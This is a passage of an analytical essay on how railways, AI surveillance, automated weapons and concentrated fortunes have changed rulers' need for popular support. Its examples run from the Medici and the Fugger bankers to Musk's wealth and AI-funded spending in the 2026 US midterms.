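|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8 per cent |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6 per cent |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7 per cent |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4 per cent |

Armies grew in every century, but until the twentieth they grew roughly in line with population. Onorato and colleagues think food was the main limit on their size. Armies on the march lived off the surrounding land, and Napoleon's had to move fast partly to avoid starving. Railways could carry enough food and ammunition for millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them.

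France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. After that year, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform rose by 2.1 percentage points. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for factors such as population and income. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war usually took over existing lines and did not lay more track than others, which makes it less likely that preparation for war explains the link. Britain provides another check. Its army grew by 1,231 per cent between 1813 and 1917, while the number of sailors in its navy, which had no use for trains, grew by a little over 150 per cent.

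The French Revolution matters much less in these figures than in most histories. In 1793 France declared that anyone could be called on to defend the nation, and many scholars date mass warfare from then. Onorato and colleagues found no significant increase across the great powers after 1789. France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak in 1747, but its population had grown too, so the share of its people in uniform rose by only about 60 per cent. By 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's had been in 1812. Nationalism may have made people willing to fight, but no government could feed an army that large before railways.

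The trend then reversed. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became effective, mobilisation fell by about as much as it had risen after 1859. A state that can hit a target accurately from hundreds of kilometres away has less reason to send a large army to attack it. The study's evidence for this part is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and the link with cruise missiles disappears if both world wars are left out. Mobilisation may have fallen only because nobody has fought another war on that scale.

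### Whether soldiers won the vote

These results show that technology can change how many soldiers a government wants, but not that the soldiers gained any power. The usual argument is that a government that conscripts everyone has to offer something in return, including the vote. One can check the timing by comparing Onorato and colleagues' dates for universal conscription (conscription that rich men couldn't buy their way out of) with the dates when all or nearly all men could vote in national elections.

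| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867 | 54 years |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 | 39 years |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 | 52 years |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 | 43 years |
| France | 1905 | 1848 | The vote came 57 years earlier |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 | 5 years |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 | 2 years |

Britain and Italy fit the argument well. Italy's 1912 law let most men vote at 30 but those who had done military service at 21, and Britain in 1918 lowered the voting age to 19 for men who had served in the war. However, Prussia and Japan conscripted two generations of men before letting them all vote, while France let all men vote before it made conscription universal. China has had universal conscription since 1953 and has never held a competitive national election. Conscription also cannot directly explain why women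 got the vote, though their work in wartime factories may have helped in some countries.

Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in the military, other things being equal. But this could just as well mean that people who already have a vote are more willing to fight. At most, the evidence supports the claim that a large war sometimes speeds up reforms people were already demanding. The benefits also went beyond voting, since the mass wars of the twentieth century came with steeper taxes on the rich and, many scholars argue, helped create the welfare state.

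Armies shrank in the decades after 1970, yet dozens of countries became democratic, from Portugal in 1974 to Eastern Europe in 1989. This counts against the view that democracy depends mainly on rulers' need for soldiers. But these governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so people seem to have lost only one kind of leverage. We therefore can't tell from the history of armies what would happen if people lost every kind.

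### Why fewer supporters mean fewer public goods

Selectorate theory gives a more general account of how rulers reward the people they need. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that every leader mainly wants to stay in office and does so by rewarding a group of supporters, called the winning coalition. A leader can give its members private goods, such as cash, contracts or protection from prosecution, which only they receive. He can also provide public goods, such as roads, clean water and honest courts, which benefit everyone in the country.

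Suppose a ruler has a budget of $1 billion in a country of two million people. If he needs the support of 1,000 generals and officials, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs the support of a million voters, he can give each of them only $1,000. Suppose also that public goods such as roads are worth three times what they cost, so that spending the whole budget on them would give every resident $1,500 worth of benefits. The voters would prefer this to the cash, but the generals and officials would much rather have $1 million each.

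Real rulers do some of both, because the first clinic in a town is worth more than the tenth. One simple way to represent this is to let people value each kind of benefit at its square root. The budget that pleases supporters most then follows a short rule:

public spending ÷ private spending = 3 × supporters ÷ population

| Supporters needed | Spent on public goods | Private payment per supporter | Public benefit per resident |
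|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.5 million | About $998,500 | $2.25 |
| 100,000 | $130 million | About $8,700 | $196 |
| 1,000,000 | $600 million | $400 | $900 |

The ruler in the first row need not be crueller than the one in the last. Bueno de Mesquita's favourite illustration is Leopold II, who reigned in Belgium as a constitutional king while the country extended schooling and the vote. He owned the Congo personally and held it with a small armed force, and his agents there used murder and mutilation to collect rubber. Race and distance also help to explain the difference, but Leopold depended far more on the people he governed in Belgium than on those in the Congo.

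The second part of the theory is that supporters' loyalty depends on how many people are eligible to be supporters, a group that Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues call the selectorate. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from a million people, a supporter who helps to overthrow him has perhaps one chance in a thousand of a place in the next ruler's coalition. That supporter will probably stay loyal even if the ruler keeps much of the money. If only 1,200 people have the necessary skills, the chance is five in six, so the ruler has to pay his supporters well and watch them closely.

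AI might not make a ruler safe. Robot soldiers might reduce the number of people he needs from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred engineers, but each engineer would be powerful if nobody else could do their work. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups considers systems that could do the engineering as well. Until such systems exist, automation might leave a ruler with a small coalition that demands more than the large one it replaced. The public would lose its influence whether or not the ruler still needed engineers.

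The evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the original statistical tests hadn't properly separated the size of a coalition from democracy in general, and that many of the results disappeared when they separated the two. There are also rulers with small coalitions who are generous. Qatar and Kuwait give their citizens free healthcare and schooling, although most residents are foreign workers, who get much less.

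A very productive economy might make such generosity common. With the numbers above, a ruler with 1,000 supporters would provide the same $900 of public goods per person if his budget were 400 times larger. But he could later reduce that spending, just as he could reduce a guaranteed income.

### What cameras and software can replace

A ruler also needs people to watch everyone else. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale. The best evidence on whether AI surveillance also helps a government keep control comes from China.

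In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports with government contract records. They used a database of world news to find 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then matched the Chinese finance ministry's list of nearly three million government contracts to 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software, and identified about 28,000 contracts between these firms and the police or other security bodies.

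Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads local governments to buy the technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much figures typically vary), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.7 of a contract for every 18 extra incidents. Some other local change might have caused both, so they also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather, which local officials can't control. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, for example. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 of a standard deviation.

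Finding out whether the software works is harder, because the places that buy the most of it are the ones that expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, comparing how much unrest followed weather that favoured it in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition and in prefectures that had bought little. A one-standard-deviation increase in the technology reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no noticeable difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services.

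Police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is direct evidence that machines replaced some of the people a government uses to keep control, but it concerns only new hires, and the departments still employed large forces. Within two years of a first contract awarded after unrest, a supplier had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. A government that buys AI to control its population may therefore help its AI industry advance.

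The estimate for software without cameras is barely distinguishable from zero in some versions of the test. The data also depend on news reports, so they miss unreported protests, although Beraja and colleagues argue that China's censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone. The researchers don't claim that the regime owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after years of such purchases, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and within two weeks the government dropped most of the rules.

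Cameras can also help police detain people days or weeks after a protest. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, recorded at least 454 people detained after that kind of delay in 2021, 363 of them in connection with an April rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OVD-Info attributes the increase in such arrests to facial recognition and the monitoring of social networks. They were still few compared with the thousands of people police detained on the street that year.

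Arrests after a protest matter because they take away the safety of a crowd. If 10,000 people march and the police can arrest 300 that day, each marcher runs a 3 per cent risk. If cameras have identified everyone, the same officers can keep making 300 arrests a day and arrest nine in ten of the marchers within a month. Most people who can work this out will stay at home.

General-purpose AI may make such tools easier to build. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. In their promotional material, the users described sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. ChatGPT saved some programmers' time, but the users still had to design the tool.

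Information alone doesn't keep a government in power, though. The Stasi knew a great deal about the people who marched in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, but there were about 70,000 of them, and the authorities decided not to use force. Better cameras would have given the police more names, but the government lacked confidence that night that its forces would, and could, stop the march. The Berlin Wall opened within weeks.

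### Whether machines can hold a country

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that if armed machines removed this last doubt, a state's ability to produce weapons might no longer depend on its popularity. Emperors used to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they policed, so that sympathy wouldn't interfere. The essay suggests that autonomous weapons would offer the same advantage on a much larger scale.

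The main objection in the comments is that winning battles is easier than controlling the population afterward. Modern guerrillas can make an occupation ruinously expensive, as the United States found in Afghanistan. A government facing mass protests at home has much the same problem as an occupier: it must persuade people to cooperate, because a modern economy produces little for a ruler whom everyone is trying to sabotage. The critic doubts that robots are any better than riflemen at persuading people. He argues that no number of robots could secure even a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby.

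The reply is that this assumes the ruler wants something from the population. If robots dig the ore, build the goods and make more robots, he needs only the mine and the factory, not the loyalty of the people around them. Rulers have sometimes come close to this already. Most of Equatorial Guinea's oil lies offshore, where its citizens can't easily interfere, and Teodoro Obiang has ruled the country since 1979 with little need for their consent. Nigeria's oil is partly in the Niger Delta, among villages and creeks, and militants there reduced production so much that in 2009 the government offered them an amnesty and monthly payments.

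An automated economy would probably be more like the Niger Delta than an offshore oil field, at least at first, because data centres need power lines, substations, cooling water and spare parts, and most of these are near people. Saboteurs might be able to cut off a robot's electricity even if they couldn't defeat the robot itself. But guarding a few hundred sites is much easier than governing every town, and a ruler might choose sites that are easy to guard.

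The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggests at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents, or 800,000 for a country of 40 million. If machines let one person do the work of ten, 80,000 would be enough. Those 80,000 people could still refuse orders, but a ruler could choose them much more carefully and pay them far better. So even if the critic is right that machines can't replace everyone, the protection that people get from a ruler's need for soldiers would shrink by nine-tenths.

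According to one commenter, the two sides really differ over whether a ruler would be willing to kill. The critic assumes that few rulers would choose mass killing. But mass killing has usually required thousands of helpers, some of whom refused, warned the victims or talked afterwards. Obedient machines would make it easier in the same circumstances where the critic's argument depends on its being rare.

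Other commenters say that some recent wars didn't require an occupation because the attacker only wanted to destroy the enemy's missiles, factories or air defences. This is a good point about wars between states, but it has little bearing on a ruler who wants to control his own country, because he has to live with the population he governs. Most people also already obey his officials out of habit, which gives him an advantage over a foreign invader. An elected leader who automated his security forces while still popular might not face a hostile population until it was too late for anyone to resist.

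A final objection is that a ruler who depended on very few people would probably fail anyway, because advisers would flatter him, talented people would leave or keep quiet, and someone would have to succeed him. These problems have ended many dictatorships, but often only after decades, and AI might ease some of them, such as the shortage of talent.

### How far replacement has gone

AI has barely begun to replace people in ordinary work. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures discussed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026. A firm counts as a user whether AI drafts its emails or runs its warehouse, so the figure doesn't show how many firms could manage without their staff.

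Young workers are the main exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they did not find the same pattern across the workforce. Governments still get most of their tax from people's work, and a general strike would still stop almost any country. But if jobs disappear mainly because firms hire fewer beginners, nobody in particular loses a job, so a strike against the losses is hard to organise.

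The war in Ukraine shows how far machines have replaced soldiers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* cites it as evidence of what drones do to riflemen. A commenter objects that both armies use drones and infantry together, and that infantry matter as much as ever while expensive armour matters less. The war mostly supports the commenter. Small drones have taken over much of the scouting and many of the strikes that used to need artillery or aircraft, and ground robots carry supplies and evacuate some of the wounded. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only robots and drones.

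But those machines needed pilots, mechanics and programmers, and armies still need soldiers to hold trenches. Ukraine was short of soldiers in 2024, so it lowered the minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25. Drones have therefore changed which people an army needs more than they have reduced the number. They may give some people more leverage, since a skilled pilot is harder to replace than a rifleman, and Ukraine has relied on volunteers and small workshops to design and build many of its drones.

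Russia has needed soldiers just as badly, and by its officials' figures it recruited more than 30,000 a month in 2024 and 2025. It attracted them largely with signing bonuses that exceed a year's wages in many regions. In selectorate theory, these bonuses are private goods. The men who accepted them got money but gained no say in how the country is run.

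## Rich families of the past and the modern state

Russia's government can buy soldiers with signing bonuses because it has tax and oil revenue. In the past, a few private families and companies were also rich enough to hire armies or to help decide who would command them. If they could rival a state, the owners of very profitable AI might do so too. But states are now far larger, and most rich people no longer keep soldiers.

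### How the Medici ran Florence without holding office

Cosimo de' Medici owned a bank with branches across Europe. He dominated Florence from 1434 until his death in 1464, although it was a republic whose highest officials served two-month terms. He held the top post for only three terms and rarely gave a public speech. Foreign princes still did business at his house, to the dismay of the officials they bypassed.

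In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) asked where this control came from. They compared the families that supported the Medici with those that opposed them, using a 1427 tax survey and records of marriages, loans and business partnerships.

| | Medici party | Opponents | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically important families | 42 | 41 | 126 |
| Median family wealth, in florins | 20,874 | 21,053 | 9,052 |
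| Families with more than 100,000 florins | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Families that first reached the governing council in 1343 or later | 16 | 7 | 64 |

The Medici party and its rivals in Florence were about equally rich, so wealth alone can't explain why the Medici won. Palla Strozzi, the richest man in the city, was on the losing side and spent the rest of his life in exile. The Medici party included more families that had recently risen into politics, but it also had plenty of old ones.

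According to Padgett and Ansell, the Medici won because they alone connected the separate groups within the elite. They married into old families and did business with newer ones. Their supporters from different groups were connected mainly through Cosimo, so they would have found it hard to organise against him. Their party seems to have formed around him before he saw how he could use it.

*5 Centrality*, a teaching page that uses a simplified, 16-family version of the data, counts six marriage ties for the Medici, more than for any other family. In *Social and Economic Networks* (2008), the economist Matthew Jackson used the same 16 families to measure how often a family was on the shortest chain of marriages connecting two others. The Medici were on about 52 per cent of these chains and the richer Strozzi on about 10 per cent.

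The difference mattered in September 1434, a year after Cosimo's enemies had exiled him. When a new council seemed likely to recall Cosimo, his enemies' leader, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, called out armed men. Several of Rinaldo's important allies hesitated, and Strozzi turned up almost alone and then went home. Cosimo returned within weeks. Florence chose its officials by drawing names from bags, and Cosimo's allies kept this system but made sure the bags for the highest posts contained only a few safe names.

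The Medici family's control of Florence was less secure than it looked. The city expelled them in 1494 and again in 1527, and foreign armies brought them back both times. Their money and connections kept them in power only while other Florentines cooperated.

### A banker and an imperial election

In 1519 seven German princes had to choose a new Holy Roman emperor, and two kings competed to pay them. Charles of Spain spent 851,918 florins and won. Jakob Fugger, a banker and mine owner from Augsburg, lent him 543,585 florins, or 64 per cent. The Welsers, another Augsburg family, lent 143,333, and Italian bankers supplied the other 165,000. Fugger's loan equalled more than a quarter of his firm's value when his heirs assessed it in 1527.

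Charles could hardly have competed for the crown without Fugger's loan, but the money was not the only reason he won. The French king had offered large sums as well, some princes feared having him as emperor, and troops in Habsburg pay were camped near the election. In 1523 Fugger wrote to Charles to remind him how much he had needed the loan and to ask for repayment. An imperial prosecutor had recently charged Fugger and other large merchants with running monopolies, and Charles had the case stopped.

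Debt made Charles V and the Fuggers dependent on each other. Charles repaid them partly by letting them collect the income from church lands and a mercury mine in Spain. But they could not force an emperor to pay, and they kept lending to protect what they had already lent. In 1557 the Spanish crown suspended payments to its creditors, and the Fuggers lost heavily.

Governments went on needing individual bankers for centuries. In 1895 the US Treasury was running out of gold and had to buy about 3.5 million ounces from a group led by J. P. Morgan. The United States now has a central bank and borrows from a huge number of investors, so no single lender has Fugger's position.

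A company that supplies a government's technology might also have power over it. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Controlling the service was enough to give him that power, without an army or a trillion dollars. A government that ran its offices and weapons on one company's AI would depend on the owner in the same way, though a government with enough capacity could build a substitute or take the company over.

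### A company with its own army

The East India Company came closer than any family to matching a modern state's military power. It began in 1600 with a royal charter to trade in Asia. It had about 18,000 soldiers in 1763 and about 154,000 by 1805, most of them Indian. Britain's regular army, then fighting Napoleon, was about the same size. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) puts the Company's army at about 200,000 men in 1803, twice the size of Britain's. The ratio depends on which troops are counted, but by either estimate a private company had an army on the scale of a great power's.

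The East India Company used taxes to pay for conquests that no merchant could have funded out of trading profits. In 1765, after the Company had won two battles, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where at least 20 million people lived. Bengal's taxes then paid for the soldiers who conquered the next territory. When famine struck in 1770, the Company kept collecting taxes, and millions died.

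A company can pool the savings of thousands of investors, so none of them has to be very rich, and unlike a family, it doesn't depend on one heir being competent. Looking only at personal fortunes may therefore miss companies that control far more wealth than any of their owners has. The chief executives of AI companies, for example, may direct hundreds of billions of dollars without owning much of it.

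But the Company depended on Parliament for its charter. In 1695 investigators found that it had spent tens of thousands of pounds on bribes to keep its privileges, and Parliament sent its former governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, to the Tower of London. In 1773 it needed a £1.4 million loan from the government and had to accept regulation in return. Ministers took control of its political decisions in 1784. Its army was thousands of miles from the people who made these rules, and there is no sign that its soldiers would have fought them.

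A mutiny by its own soldiers eventually ended the East India Company's rule in India. In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in its Bengal army rebelled. The British government suppressed the rebellion and took over the Company's territories the following year.

### How the rich gave up their armies

In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters offers a general theory that covers cases like these. He defines oligarchs as people who control enough wealth to use it to defend their fortunes and position. They face two threats: someone may take their property, and someone, usually a government, may take part of their income. Winters sorts oligarchies by how the rich deal with these threats.

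| Type | Who protects the property of the rich | Examples in Winters |
|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each rich man, with his own fighters | Medieval warlords, feuding families in Appalachia |
| Ruling | The rich together, through institutions they run | Ancient Athens and Rome, Venice |
| Sultanistic | One ruler, who can also take it away | Indonesia under Suharto, the Philippines under Marcos |
| Civil | A state bound by laws that the rich can't individually overrule | The United States, Singapore |

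In a civil oligarchy the rich have disarmed. Courts and police protect their property, so they can concentrate on their income, and they pay lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes low. Winters thinks this is compatible with democracy, because voters can decide a great deal while the richest people still protect their fortunes. Civil oligarchy can also exist with very little electoral competition, as in Singapore.

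The change from the first type to the last took centuries and depended on taxes. In 1439 the French king Charles VII claimed the sole right to raise troops, and forbade lords to levy their own version of the main royal tax. Some great nobles revolted and lost. From 1445 the royal tax paid for a permanent cavalry of several thousand men. Regular revenue let a king keep soldiers in peacetime, and these soldiers made the revenue easier to collect. A lord who had to call up his tenants for each quarrel couldn't match a permanent army.

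Weapons also became more expensive. Artillery could break castle walls, and modern fortresses cost more than most nobles could afford. In 1626 the French crown ordered the demolition of fortified places away from the frontiers, though nobles raised armies against the crown once more in the mid-1600s. In England taxes rose from about 3 per cent of national income in the 1680s to about 9 per cent a generation later and nearly 20 per cent by the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

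Many nobles accepted royal armies because they got something in return, such as a tax exemption in Prussia, posts as officers, or seats in the parliament that set the taxes. State protection also suited property owners, since it cost less than a private war and was more reliable.

Private force lasted longer in the United States, but it was already weak by the end of the nineteenth century. Andrew Carnegie was one of the richest men in the world when workers went on strike at his steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892. His company sent about 300 armed agents from the Pinkerton detective agency, but the strikers fought them for a day and made them surrender. The company got its steelworks back only after the governor sent about 8,500 militiamen.

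People who rely on the state to protect their property can lose it if nothing constrains the ruler. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003. He had funded opposition parties but had no armed force to resist with. He spent ten years in prison, and the state acquired most of his oil company. Yevgeny Prigozhin had a private army, the Wagner Group, and in June 2023 he marched part of it towards Moscow. He gave up within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. Wagner was less private than it seemed, since President Vladimir Putin said the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles in a year.

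Winters's theory explains why a modern fortune is a poor substitute for an army. Most of that fortune is shares, which are legal claims that have value only while courts enforce them. The theory is less useful for judging how much rich people get from politics, because a low tax rate may result from their lobbying or from many voters wanting one too.

### Rockefeller and Musk

Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil. In January 2026 he put Rockefeller's wealth at about 2 per cent of America's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, and Musk's at about $700 billion. TASS's *Musk's wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026) puts Musk's wealth at $902 billion on 3 December, using Bloomberg's index, up from $461.7 billion a year earlier.

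The biographer Ron Chernow puts Rockefeller's peak fortune at about $900 million in 1913, when US GDP was about $39 billion and the federal government collected $714 million. The comparison for Musk uses federal revenue of about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. GDP was running at about $31.5 trillion a year in early 2026. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports real growth at annual rates of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter and 4.3 per cent in the third. Adding inflation suggests a GDP of about $33 trillion by the autumn, and the last three rows use this estimate.

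| Fortune | Value | Share of US GDP | Share of a year's federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, 1913 | $0.9 billion | 2.3 per cent | 126 per cent |
| Musk, January 2026 | $700 billion | 2.2 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Musk, 5 October 2026 | $1,042 billion | 3.2 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Musk, 25 November 2026 | $813 billion | 2.5 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Musk, 3 December 2026 | $902 billion | 2.7 per cent | 17 per cent |

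Musk is now somewhat richer relative to GDP than Rockefeller was, which supports the claim that the largest American fortune has regained or passed its old relative size. Relative to federal revenue, Musk's fortune is about a seventh the size of Rockefeller's, because the federal government collected less than 2 per cent of GDP in 1913 and collects about 17 per cent now. The federal government was also unusually small then compared with states and cities, which raised more than twice as much in taxes. Rockefeller's fortune equalled roughly two-fifths of a year's federal, state and local taxes combined, and Musk's equals about an eighth. Government revenue has therefore outgrown the largest fortune whether or not state and local taxes are included, but by less than the table suggests.

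Both ratios compare a fortune, which is an amount owned at one moment, with GDP or revenue, which are yearly totals. Musk could spend his fortune only once, and at the federal government's 2025 rate of spending it would last about seven weeks. Rockefeller's would have lasted about fifteen months at the 1913 rate. Comparing income with income is fairer. If each fortune earned 5 per cent a year, Rockefeller would have received $45 million, or 6 per cent of federal revenue, and Musk would receive $45 billion, or 0.9 per cent.

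Even seven weeks is an overestimate, because nobody could sell this much stock at the quoted price. That price comes from trades in a small fraction of a company's shares. If the founder tried to sell his whole stake, the price would fall, because far more shares than usual would be for sale and buyers would wonder whether he knew of a problem. Forbes says about four-fifths of Musk's fortune is in SpaceX (Victoria, *Elon Musk Is Now Worth $887.2 Billion, More Than Twice Jeff Bezos*). To help pay $44 billion for Twitter in 2022, he sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares. Tesla's share price fell by 65 per cent that year, partly because of his sales.

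The quoted value also moves a lot by itself. Money.pl's *Świat znów ma bilionera. Majątek napędzają dwa biznesy* (2026) reports that Musk gained $65 billion on 5 October alone, which took his fortune to $1.042 trillion. Seven weeks later the same index put it at $813 billion, according to International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). He lost $229 billion in that time but no noticeable influence, which is a good reason not to treat the daily figure as a measure of power. A rich person can also raise money without giving up control by borrowing against shares, though usually only for part of their value.

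In all but about ten countries, the whole government collects less than $902 billion a year. A fortune of this size could matter much more to a small state with few trained officials than to the United States.

Rockefeller's fortune was larger than the federal government's revenue, but it didn't give him control of the government. In 1911 he suffered his largest political defeat when the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil. Shares in the separate companies then rose so much that his wealth roughly tripled in two years, reaching its peak. In 1913 the states ratified the amendment that allowed a federal income tax. Around the same time Congress refused to charter his charitable foundation, so he got a charter from New York State instead.

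### Capturing a state costs less than rivalling it

Someone who can influence the government doesn't need to match its revenue. Fugger spent far less than it would have cost to conquer an empire. Buterin complains that business and government are merging when they should limit each other. If he is right, people can't rely on a large state to protect them from the very rich, because the two may be on the same side.

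The economist Paul Krugman thinks the United States has already gone a long way in this direction. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) says the country would probably have contained the damage if AI had arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive, regulators were strong and wealth was much more equal. AI has instead arrived when a handful of billionaires have enormous political influence. In his account, concentrated wealth leads to low taxes on capital and weak competition policy, which concentrate wealth further. He allows that AI might provoke a reaction against this.

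Krugman says wealth at the top is far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age, the decades of rapid industrial growth before 1914. The figures for one man support only the weaker claim that it is somewhat more concentrated, but Krugman is writing about a wider group. The ten richest people in the world, all American men, together had $2.8 trillion on 1 December 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). That equals about 8.5 per cent of US GDP.

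Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford University, explains where such fortunes come from in a March 2024 essay for Project Syndicate. When companies compete through technology, one or two of them win, rather than all of them earning a little less as prices fall. The winners protect their position with patents, regular updates and purchases of smaller rivals, and potential competitors find it safer to cooperate with them. Kurz therefore divides a company's income into wages, a normal return on capital, and monopoly profits from its market power.

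Kurz estimates that monopoly profits reached 31 per cent of corporate income in the first Gilded Age, and have reached about 25 per cent in the second, which he dates from 1981. Expected monopoly profits made up three-quarters of the value of American shares in 2019. Since few people own much of a successful company in its early years, most of the gain goes to a small group, who can spend it on lobbying, campaigns and the media. Kurz also points out that X and Meta, two of the main places where Americans get political news, are each controlled by a single billionaire.

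Some of this history is encouraging. Between 1895 and 1904, more than 2,000 American firms merged into 157 large ones, yet voters then elected governments that broke up monopolies and taxed the rich. Even at its peak, market power apparently didn't turn into permanent political power. But those voters had leverage because the economy needed their work, and the federal government had never been very rich or very useful to capture.

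Musk's career suggests that money can give someone political access that almost no other citizen has, but that a president can withdraw it at any time. Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly in support of Donald Trump, and in early 2025 he led the new administration's effort to cut federal agencies. He left after about four months and quarrelled with Trump, who threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

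### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are the largest test so far of whether AI companies can buy the politicians they want. Leading the Future, a campaign network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped to fund, wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, gives both groups' spending and results.

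| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected by the time of the report | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates did better, but many of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so close races are better evidence of what its money achieved. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency groups together. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Much of this was crypto money, since the crypto group Fairshake alone spent $166 million over the whole election.

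Two races show how hard it is to tell what money does. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on which committees you count, on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

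Musk spent more than all of these groups combined. He put over $445 million into the elections, including about $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). Democrats also took control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their victory to anger about data centres. An exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

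These results are evidence against the idea that money can simply buy elections, at least when voters care about an issue and the national mood favors the other side. They don't show that the money had no effect, because donors often spend most where their candidate is in trouble, and Graham might have lost by more without it. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries, where fewer people vote and it thought its money would have more effect. Bores's defeat is consistent with that expectation.

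Donors whose candidate wins don't always get the policies they want, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. But donors need much less support to block a law than to pass one. A bill has to pass both houses and usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. This helps companies that oppose federal regulation, but it also helps their opponents, because a national law overriding stricter state laws would need the same votes.

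The donors could have spent far more. Musk's $445 million was about 0.05 per cent of his fortune. The same share would be about $95 for an American household with the median wealth of about $193,000. All candidates and groups together spent roughly $15 billion on the 2024 federal elections, less than 2 per cent of his fortune. The midterms therefore tested only a small part of what such a fortune could pay for. Nobody has tried spending ten times as much, which might produce very little extra, since people can see only so many advertisements, or might produce a stronger reaction.

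### If money needed no recruits

Brockman had promised Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew the offer after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. This was a small matter, but it shows that a company's staff can influence even how its head spends his own money. AIs doing the same jobs would not put that pressure on him.

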